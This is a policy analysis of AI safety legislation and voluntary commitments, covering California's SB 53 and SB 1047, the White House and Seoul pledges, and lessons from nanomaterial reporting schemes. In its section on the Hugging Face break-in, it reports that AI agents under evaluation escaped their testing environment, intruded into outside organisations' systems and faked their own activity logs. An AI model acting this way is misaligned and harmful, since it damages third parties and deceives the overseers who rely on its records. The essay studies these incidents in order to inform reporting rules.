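Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, but a model counts as a frontier model only if it "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. On a strict reading, a company that lost control of its first such model halfway through training would have a duty to report incidents but no frontier model to report on.

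The table applies both laws to three models from one large developer, assuming that each has passed the relevant compute threshold.

| Model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| On sale to the public | All the duties for models with systemic risk | Framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports and transparency report |
| In testing, with a release planned | Notification, and a risk assessment that covers development | Framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports |
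| Kept inside the company for good | Possibly none, depending on how far the preamble counts | Framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports |

On paper, then, California covers internal use better than the EU. Whether that matters in practice depends on what counts as an incident.

### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. California's SB 53 was in force, and its reporting duty applies to unreleased models as well as released ones. The form that the state must provide for reports includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. But state officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

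The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

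A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

The break-in was the kind of conduct the drafters had in mind, but it did far too little damage to qualify. Nobody reported an injury, which rules out the first and third kinds. The second kind would have needed losses on the scale of a major hurricane. Because the limit applies to each incident separately, two thousand break-ins costing $900,000 each would do $1.8 billion of damage without any of them reaching it.

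Only the fourth kind requires no harm, and it is the hardest to judge. The news site Mission Local reports that METR, the independent evaluator, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so the exclusion does not cover its evaluation, contrary to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The deception must also show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The Act does not define that phrase, and the company makes the first judgment.

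Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not intended to have AI companies report every security incident to the state. Neither official mentioned training compute in the remarks Mission Local quoted. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits deception.

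So the harm requirement is enough to explain why the state received no report. The compute threshold might also explain it, since the reporting duty covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check. At least one of the models was already on sale and another was unreleased, so some may have been above the threshold and others below it. The threshold is more likely to matter for Anthropic, since most of the models it released in 2026 were below it. The state encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require it.

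The harm requirement also seems to have been written with a finished product in mind. One of SB 53's opening findings describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. When a product on sale goes wrong, the evidence is usually injuries and losses. A model in testing is more likely to give a warning that hurts nobody, and airlines report near misses because those also give warnings without causing harm.

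A duty to report incidents also does little unless companies look for them. At the August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that news of the OpenAI incident had prompted her company to review 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it does not start for incidents left undiscovered in a company's logs.

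### Senator Wiener's earlier bill

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought it was a strong law but that there was more work to do. By September he was arguing that the state should have passed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

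The text of SB 1047 gives him some support. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report an incident, even one that caused no harm, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in a way that no user had requested. According to the California Legislature's summary, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026.

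But SB 1047 defined a critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so officials would still have had to decide whether the break-in made harm on that scale more likely. The bill also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and above a minimum training cost. In his veto message, Newsom objected to that focus on the largest models, saying it could give the public "a false sense of security". He then signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. Wiener is probably right that the incident would have been harder to leave out under SB 1047.

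### Proposals to start earlier

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. That would address the problem with Anthropic's logs, because Anthropic would have to check them.

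OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, under which the model's conduct must be capable of getting past a third party's security and compromising that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify, because the definition requires no injury or billion-dollar loss. But a definition modelled on the last accident can miss a different kind of accident, just as a list of weapons can miss a new weapon. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. If they took over the site without reaching anything confidential, the developer would not have to report it.

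In November California published broader recommendations, drawn up by its Government Operations Agency with four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main changes. The state would write baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incidents, and maintain verified procedures for shutting a model down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

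Independent testing during training would apply even to a model that the company never sells, so the duty to test would no longer depend on release. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing they devote to automating AI development. A law about released products would not cover that work, which is internal and does not result in a product.

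The shutdown power would probably not have helped in July. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. State officials could not have ordered OpenAI to stop something it did not know it was doing. The power would be more useful when a company knows about a problem and refuses to act, which is how Lost Coast Outpost describes its purpose. In a case like July's, the company would first need to detect the problem by monitoring the test.

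The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. New York's law already allows only 72 hours. Illinois also requires incident reports, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes both states' laws as frameworks inspired by SB 53. A shorter deadline gives officials more time to respond to an incident that meets the definition. It would have made no difference in the case of the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials said was not reportable.

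None of the November recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

### The case for a narrow law

Supporters of a narrow law argue that legislators know too little to write detailed rules and will know even less about next year's models. AEI, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Developers state their own safety commitments, and the law holds them to those commitments. A company can then change its methods without breaking a statute that assumed the old ones.

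The California Assembly's analysts said SB 53 took a "light-touch approach" for much the same reason. After the veto, Newsom had convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues trace "trust but verify" to that report. Under this approach, governments let companies design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and check what they disclose. The law therefore mainly produces information, which legislators can use to write better rules later.

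Others oppose state laws of this kind. OpenAI (2025) asked California to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had held back the state's aerospace industry. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local after the break-in that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said the federal government was the better regulator. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, so for now their position leaves the matter to the states that have acted and to the companies.

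The argument against prescriptive rules is a strong objection to the plan for state safety standards, which could fix today's methods in law, but a weak objection to a wider duty to report incidents. A company that must tell the state when its model breaks into someone else's computer can still build the model however it likes. If the purpose of SB 53 is to gather evidence before a disaster, a reporting rule that mostly applies only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage defeats that purpose. Ziosi and colleagues support the law's approach and also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

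A better objection to wide reporting is that officials could miss important cases among the trivial ones. Developers run huge numbers of tests, many of them designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a duty to report every oddity would produce too many reports. Anthropic's review suggests that a sensible limit is possible. If developers had to report only cases in which a model entered an outside organisation's systems without permission, the company would have had to file three reports from 141,000 logs, without first estimating the damage.

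## Who is bound: voluntary pledges and the actors outside them

A voluntary pledge binds only the organisations that sign it, which leaves out those that could have signed but did not and those that did not exist when it was written. California's duties, by contrast, apply to any company whose training run crosses the compute threshold, including companies not yet founded. Governments relied on voluntary schemes for nanomaterials before they passed binding rules, and they have relied on pledges again for AI.

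### Asking companies what they made

Britain went first, in September 2006, when its environment department, Defra, opened a two-year Voluntary Reporting Scheme for engineered nanoscale materials. Defra said it had very little evidence on the risks and so could not tell how far existing controls covered them. It had sent its plans to more than 120 interested organisations, and 37 replied.

Far fewer sent data. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported six submissions after seven months, four from industry and two from academia. Defra expected more. A year later the total was nine (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). It was 11 when the scheme closed, though the European Environment Agency's chapter on nanotechnology gives 13.

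Companies told Defra that they were unsure what the scheme covered, that taking part used up resources, and that they worried about confidentiality. Their uncertainty about what it covered is understandable, since the European Union had no general definition of a nanomaterial until 2011.

The US EPA opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. Companies in the basic part reported what they already knew about their materials, while those in the in-depth part would help pay for new safety tests. EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings.

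According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies and associations had reported 123 materials by December 2008, and four companies had agreed to take part in testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later put the totals at 31 companies and 132 materials.

To estimate what was missing, the EPA compared these reports with a database of nanomaterial suppliers and an inventory of consumer products. It concluded that companies had left out about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, estimated that companies had reported 123 out of more than 1,800, or about 7 percent.

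The estimate is rough because the supplier database mixed research samples with commercial products and included foreign firms, and the EPA had to choose a cut-off for what counted as commercial. But even if there were only half as many materials as estimated, companies had reported only about one in seven.

The reports also left out much of the information the EPA most needed. Companies usually described a material, its uses and how they handled it, but very few sent studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) stressed how little the programme had revealed. The EPA also could not tell whether each participant had reported all of its materials.

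The EPA still called the programme a success, because it had learned things in under a year that it would not otherwise have known. The reports had also helped it to identify several companies that existing law had required to notify it about their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes. That may have given other companies a reason not to report.

### Who stayed out

Kuzma and Kuzhabekova's *Nanotechnology, voluntary oversight, and corporate social performance* (2011) compared the companies that took part in the American programme. On average, older and larger companies with many other lines of business sent more of the requested information, including health and safety data, and claimed less of it as confidential. There were exceptions, such as Dow Chemical, which reported three materials and withheld the chemical names of all three.

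The study compares participants with one another, so it can only suggest why other companies stayed away. A large chemical company already has safety staff and files reports with regulators every year, while a start-up may own one promising material, and describing it could help a competitor. People in the field told GAO that small start-ups were doing much of the development of nanomaterials, so the companies with the most reason to keep quiet may also have had much of the information.

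Fésüs (2009), in *Remarks on the emerging regulation methods of emerging nanotechnologies*, argues that voluntary codes suit the early years of a technology, when nobody knows enough to write exact laws. Companies that ignore a code can still face penalties. An association can expel a member or withdraw the right to use its logo, bad publicity can hurt sales, and a court may ask whether a company met the standard of care that others had accepted. Most of these penalties work best on companies with a reputation to lose. A start-up that sells powder to other manufacturers has no public name to damage, and may not belong to the association.

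According to Denison's *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009), France, California and Canada were all turning to compulsory reporting. California had written to several dozen companies, universities and research centres that made or imported carbon nanotubes and given them a year to supply data. France's compulsory register opened in 2013 and drew more than 3,000 declarations in its first year. That figure isn't directly comparable with the American one, because the French rule starts at 100 grams a year and also covers distributors.

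A compulsory rule can also miss small firms. When the EPA was planning a reporting rule in 2010, GAO warned that the existing exemption for small manufacturers might excuse many producers of nanomaterials. If so, the start-ups that had ignored the voluntary scheme could have avoided the compulsory one too.

### The DuPont framework

The Nano Risk Framework of June 2007 asked companies to examine their own products instead of reporting to a government. The chemical company DuPont wrote it with Environmental Defense, as Environmental Defense Fund then called itself. Global Hand's *Environmental Defense and DuPont develop a framework for responsible nanotechnology* lists six steps:

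1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its life cycle in that use.
3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Assess ways to manage them.
5. Decide what to do, and document it.
6. Review new information regularly and adapt.

The framework is a better commitment than many because companies that follow its sixth step must reconsider when the facts change. Environmental Defense Fund's *Environmental Defense and DuPont Launch Comprehensive Tool for Evaluating and Addressing Potential* (2007) offered it to regulators, universities and companies of any size around the world.

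According to Occupational Health & Safety's *DuPont, Environmental Defense Issue Framework for Nanotechnology Safety* (2007), DuPont bound itself to the framework by making it part of its compulsory internal procedures, but said it did not see it as a substitute for regulation. The procedure affected at least one decision. Instrument Business Outlook, a trade newsletter, reported that DuPont had postponed a test of iron particles for cleaning up pollution because it lacked information about some of the risks.

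It is much less clear whether anyone else adopted the framework. The Environmental Defense Fund also offered it in Mandarin, French and Spanish, but these translations did not commit anyone to using it.

Some of the opposition came from people who had no products to assess. Two months before the launch, the Civil Society-Labor Coalition's *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007) called the proposal "fundamentally flawed" and urged everyone to reject it. According to Gale's *Labor/environmental coalition rejects nanotechnology treatise*, the 20 signatories included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the United Steelworkers. They objected that industry and its allies were taking over a job that government should do with broad public participation. The objection was reasonable, because workers and customers carry much of the risk from a nanomaterial and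 had no vote on the framework. But the only binding alternative in 2007 was a chemicals law under which a company could switch to a nanoscale powder without telling anyone.

### What the White House pledges covered

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House on AI. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to do the following:

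- test their models by attacking them, a practice known as red-teaming, with outsiders taking part
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI on major social problems.

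The July text applied the pledges only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September text changed the benchmark from the industry frontier to the best model of the company making the pledge.

The word "current" is ambiguous in the same way as "currently" in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It may refer to the day of signing or to the day a new model comes out. Suppose the best model of July 2023 rates 100 on some scale of ability, and the best model now on the market rates 140. The leading company then releases a flagship rated 150 and a small, cheap model rated 110. Another signatory, whose best model so far rated 120, releases one rated 130.

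| New model | July text, frontier of July 2023 | July text, frontier on the release day | September text, company's own best on the release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's flagship (150) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Other signatory's flagship (130) | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Leader's small model (110) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

If the frontier stays fixed at its July 2023 level, the pledge eventually covers almost every new model, including cheap ones. If the frontier moves, a company that always trails the leader by a few months never has to do anything. The September text avoids this second problem by comparing each new model with the company's own best, but it still leaves out any weaker model, even one far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023.

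Nobody had authority to choose between these readings, and the pledges carried no penalty. The companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The pledges remained after President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in 2025, because no government had made them law.

### Scoring the signatories

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text of the pledges, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence on each indicator in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed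 on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73, while Apple scored 13. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

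A company scored zero in this study when the researchers found no public evidence that it had kept a commitment, but it may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. Some high scores are also misleading. The commitment on recognising AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because half of the companies make no such models and passed automatically.

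The scores cannot show whether the pledges changed the companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. To detect an effect, researchers would need data on each company's practices before it signed, or a comparison with similar companies that did not sign.

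All 16 companies in the study made much the same promises, although their businesses differ widely. Some largely do not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights required little of them. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for a particular company or role in the supply chain, specifying what evidence would count as compliance, and requiring public progress reports.

Signatories also change. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build leading models. The pledge still applied to Inflection, but the people who might have carried it out had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft had made the same pledge, but nothing in the text required their new employer to have done so.

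In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, supporters described the pledges as a first step, praised their speed and flexibility compared with legislation, and said they let policymakers see prototypes of future rules. The EPA made a similar case for its nanomaterials programme. But a prototype is useful only if someone records how it performs, and the White House set up no way to monitor the pledges.

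### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They came from more countries than the companies that had signed the White House pledges, and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Elon Musk's company xAI, which had not joined the White House pledges, also signed.

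Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. These commitments are more precise than most of the White House ones, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

METR, the independent evaluator, counted 12 companies with a published framework in 2025. Ten were among the 16 original signatories and two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later, so six original signatories were not on the list.

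The Seoul commitments apply to models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. They cover a company that catches up with the leader, which the July 2023 text might not. They still don't cover a company that stays slightly behind, even if its models are already dangerous.

Signing does not reliably separate careful companies from careless ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published safety grades for eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and Zhipu, which had all signed in Seoul, got a D, as did DeepSeek, which had not signed. Alibaba, another non-signatory, got a D−. The grades cover safety practice in general rather than compliance with the Seoul text, but they suggest that customers and regulators can learn little from a signature alone.

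### Developers who never signed

Some companies outside the White House pledges were never invited to sign, because the White House chose whom to approach. No Chinese company took part. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The two sets of promises overlap, but no body compares how well the companies keep them.

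Other developers were too new to be asked. DeepSeek was founded in July 2023, the month of the first White House pledges. Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, launched a month after the Seoul summit. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, followed in early 2025. Experienced founders could raise large sums and start work without being bound by their former employers' pledges. The nanomaterials schemes had the same weakness, since they could not count on participation from start-ups founded after the invitations went out.

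In January 2025 DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of its reasoning model R1, and Alibaba and other Chinese companies have also released strong open-weight models. The White House pledge to protect weights covers only proprietary and unreleased ones, so it no longer applies to a model once a signatory publishes its weights, as Meta did with its Llama models.

Open weights also multiply the number of people a pledge would have to reach. Someone who downloads a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. That person has signed no pledge, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy. But open weights also let researchers examine a model closely and let small companies use it without depending on a large one.

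### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also acquire some of a signatory's abilities without touching its weights. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, works on another company's model too:

1. The copier pays for ordinary access to the model.
2. It sends a large number of questions and saves the answers.
3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

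In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University openly used an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained a small Meta model on them. The whole process cost less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much like the OpenAI model, though it was weaker overall and its makers warned that it lacked adequate safety measures.

AI companies' terms of service forbid using a model's outputs to build a competing product. The ban is hard to enforce because each question looks like ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That would be a large supply of training material, but the count does not show how much it contributed to the three companies' later progress.

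A signatory can keep its promise to protect a model's weights, yet someone else can still copy some of the model's capabilities by imitating its outputs. The copier does not have to reproduce the model's refusals and is not bound by the signatory's pledges.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies that make voluntary pledges worry about competitors that do not, and several have accounted for this in their policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

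Anthropic's policy of October 2024, which it has since rewritten, contained a similar clause. If another developer passed a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025, Meta built the comparison with other developers into its definitions by asking whether its model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a danger that other models already created would not count.

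There is a sensible case for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a rival doesn't match them. Safeguards cost money and sometimes turn away legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions resemble a weapon maker's. If a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers will use that one, and the careful company may lose customers without making anyone safer. A company that expects this may refuse to make an unconditional promise, or may make one and quietly break it. If the conditions are public, people can at least tell when the promise has changed.

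The clause might also discourage the rival. A company that drops its safeguards hopes to win customers from stricter competitors, and gains less if those competitors can respond. But this deters only rivals that want those customers, not a laboratory that gives its model weights away for other reasons.

The argument that one more unsafe model adds little risk depends on how the dangers combine. Let *r* be the chance that the rival's model leads to a disaster, and *s* the chance that the company's own model would do so without its safeguards. If the two are independent, loosening the safeguards adds

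s(1 − r)

to the chance of at least one disaster. With both at 10 percent, the total rises from 10 to 19 percent. The rival's carelessness has barely reduced the harm of copying it. If the same attackers would try the same plan with either model and get the same result, the total stays at 10 percent and the loosening adds nothing.

Deliberate misuse can come close to that second case if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain. Loss of control is closer to the first, because a model escaping its monitoring at one laboratory does not make an escape at another any less likely or harmful. A rival's conduct may therefore justify relaxing a filter on chemistry questions, but it is a poor reason for a company to relax monitoring of its own agents.

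Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker also undermine the pledges, because the least careful developer, which may have signed nothing, then determines how strict everyone else must be. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival helps but sets no minimum, since the required level falls whenever the rival's does. The company that benefits from loosening also decides whether the conditions for it are met. If the rival has published its model's weights, they stay available, so a safeguard relaxed for that reason may never be restored.

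## Who may change a commitment, and when

Any commitment that has to outlast a change in the technology needs a rule for changing it, because otherwise it will go out of date. A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does is such a rule, and the developer applies it to itself. A commitment is not binding if whoever made it can change it at will.

### The case for revision and the case for firmness

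The argument for making revision easy has five steps:

1. The people who write a commitment must guess what the technology will become.
2. Part of the guess usually turns out wrong, as it did with replicators, particle counts and training compute.
3. The commitment then covers the wrong things, or nothing.
4. The people who work closest to the technology notice this first.
5. So those people should be able to change the commitment quickly.

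Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, complain that policymakers often write a law and leave it unchanged for five to ten years, while expert knowledge of AI can go out of date within months. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, thinks countering such delays matters more than "one-off regulatory perfection".

The argument for firmness has four steps:

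1. A commitment makes a difference only when its author would rather do something else.
2. An author who can change the commitment freely will change it on those occasions.
3. So the commitment never alters what the author does.
4. Anyone who relied on it, such as a legislator who held off passing a law, received only a forecast of the author's intentions.

The argument for firmness assumes that changing a commitment costs nothing. In practice it may cost a public row, a difficult vote or a delay. Let *K* be what the author loses by keeping the commitment and *C* what the author loses by changing it. The author keeps it as long as

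K < C.

A commitment that its author can change freely lasts only while it is convenient, but one that is extremely hard to change stays in force even after it has become useless. A good procedure would make a commitment easy to change when the technology has changed and hard to change when only its author's interests have.

The two arguments are compatible if someone other than a commitment's author knows enough to change it. Reuel and Undheim doubt that this is often true of AI, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. They accept that adaptive rules carry risks, including uncertainty for those who must comply and regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the officials who oversee it.

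### Expiry dates

Legislators can force themselves to reconsider a law by giving it an expiry date. But the law may lapse at the wrong moment, as the Hague ban on bombing from balloons did in 1905, before anyone had used an aeroplane in war.

The American Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 is a closer test, because plastic guns later took an unexpected form. Congress feared plastic pistols that could pass through metal detectors, although nobody was selling one. The act banned any gun harder to detect than a test object containing 3.7 ounces of steel, initially for ten years. In May 2013 a Texas group published plans for printing a plastic pistol at home. The design complied with the law by including a block of steel, but users could leave it out.

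The Act was due to expire that December, which forced Congress to vote on it. Senator Charles Schumer wanted to require a metal part that nobody could remove, but hours before the deadline Congress renewed the old text unchanged for another ten years.

A deadline led Congress to change a surveillance law in 2015. In 2013, Edward Snowden had revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a section of the Patriot Act that was due to expire two years later. Congress let the section lapse for a day, then replaced it with a law that ended the bulk collection.

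An expiry date gives an advantage to those who are content to see the rule disappear. In 2015 it helped critics of surveillance, who could demand reform in exchange for renewal. In 2013 it helped opponents of stricter gun laws. If an AI safety law had an expiry date, the companies it bound would have the same advantage.

### Reviews on a schedule

A scheduled review avoids this problem because the rule stays in force while officials reconsider it. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) gives two conditions for this approach, often called planned adaptive regulation. When officials write the rule, they must commit to re-examining it from scratch and arrange to gather new evidence for the review. McCray and his colleagues surveyed American environmental, health and safety regulation and found few programmes that met both conditions.

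In 1977 the US Congress told the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years. The EPA's limits on particles in outdoor air use size as a proxy for harm, and it changed the size after reviews. The 1971 standard counted nearly all the dust in the air. In 1987 the EPA narrowed it to particles of 10 micrometres or less, which can get past the nose and throat. In 1997, after studies had linked finer particles to early deaths, it added a limit for particles of 2.5 micrometres or less. Congress then paid for more research on fine particles, and the National Research Council advised on what to study.

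The reviews were late, however. The EPA decided on its particle limits in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart. It finished the 1997 review only after campaigners won a court order. The deadline helped because Congress had made it a duty that outsiders could enforce. The European Commission's definition of a nanomaterial was a non-binding recommendation, and the Commission missed its own deadline for reviewing it by more than seven years.

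### Lists that experts help to amend

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires panels of experts to report on the science at least every four years. After a report, the member states can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the timetable for chemicals the treaty already lists. The new timetable binds every member, including those that voted against it, without a new ratification. The original treaty would have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996.

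Adding a new kind of chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The protocol's faster procedure worked well only for new knowledge about substances already listed. Manufacturers had replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, and the members did not agree to cover them until 2016. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to make the first additions to its lists, but its purpose clause, which the Montreal Protocol lacked, covered unlisted poisons in the meantime.

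### How California's attorney general lost the power to update

California's legislators have tried several ways of keeping an AI law current, and their vetoed 2024 bill gave the job to an agency. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold from January 2027. If it had set none, the original threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have stayed in force. But a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not have changed that figure, which would have risen only with inflation. A very capable model that was cheap to train would therefore have fallen outside the bill, whatever compute threshold the agency set.

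The first drafts of SB 53 had a similar mechanism. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill that applied to any "large developer". Until 2027 that meant anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2027 the attorney general could redefine the term by regulation each year.

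The draft limited the attorney general's power in two ways. The attorney general had to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, how early a company could tell whether the law applied to it, and whether outsiders could check this. The attorney general also could not extend the law to developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier. If such developers seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only send the legislature a proposal.

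By September, legislators had replaced the attorney general's power with an annual report in which the state's Department of Technology recommends whether they should change the definitions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the power's removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes limited the law to models above the compute threshold. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended.

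That last change made the lost power matter more. Under the July draft, a company that trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations came under the law and had to publish a transparency report for every new model, whatever its size. Under the final text, a model below that threshold needs no report. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

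The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Under the enacted text reproduced by AGORA, they may cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a reportable incident. If legislators accepted them during 2027, a new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. If that continues, a threshold that was right when recommended would be about six times too high when it took effect.

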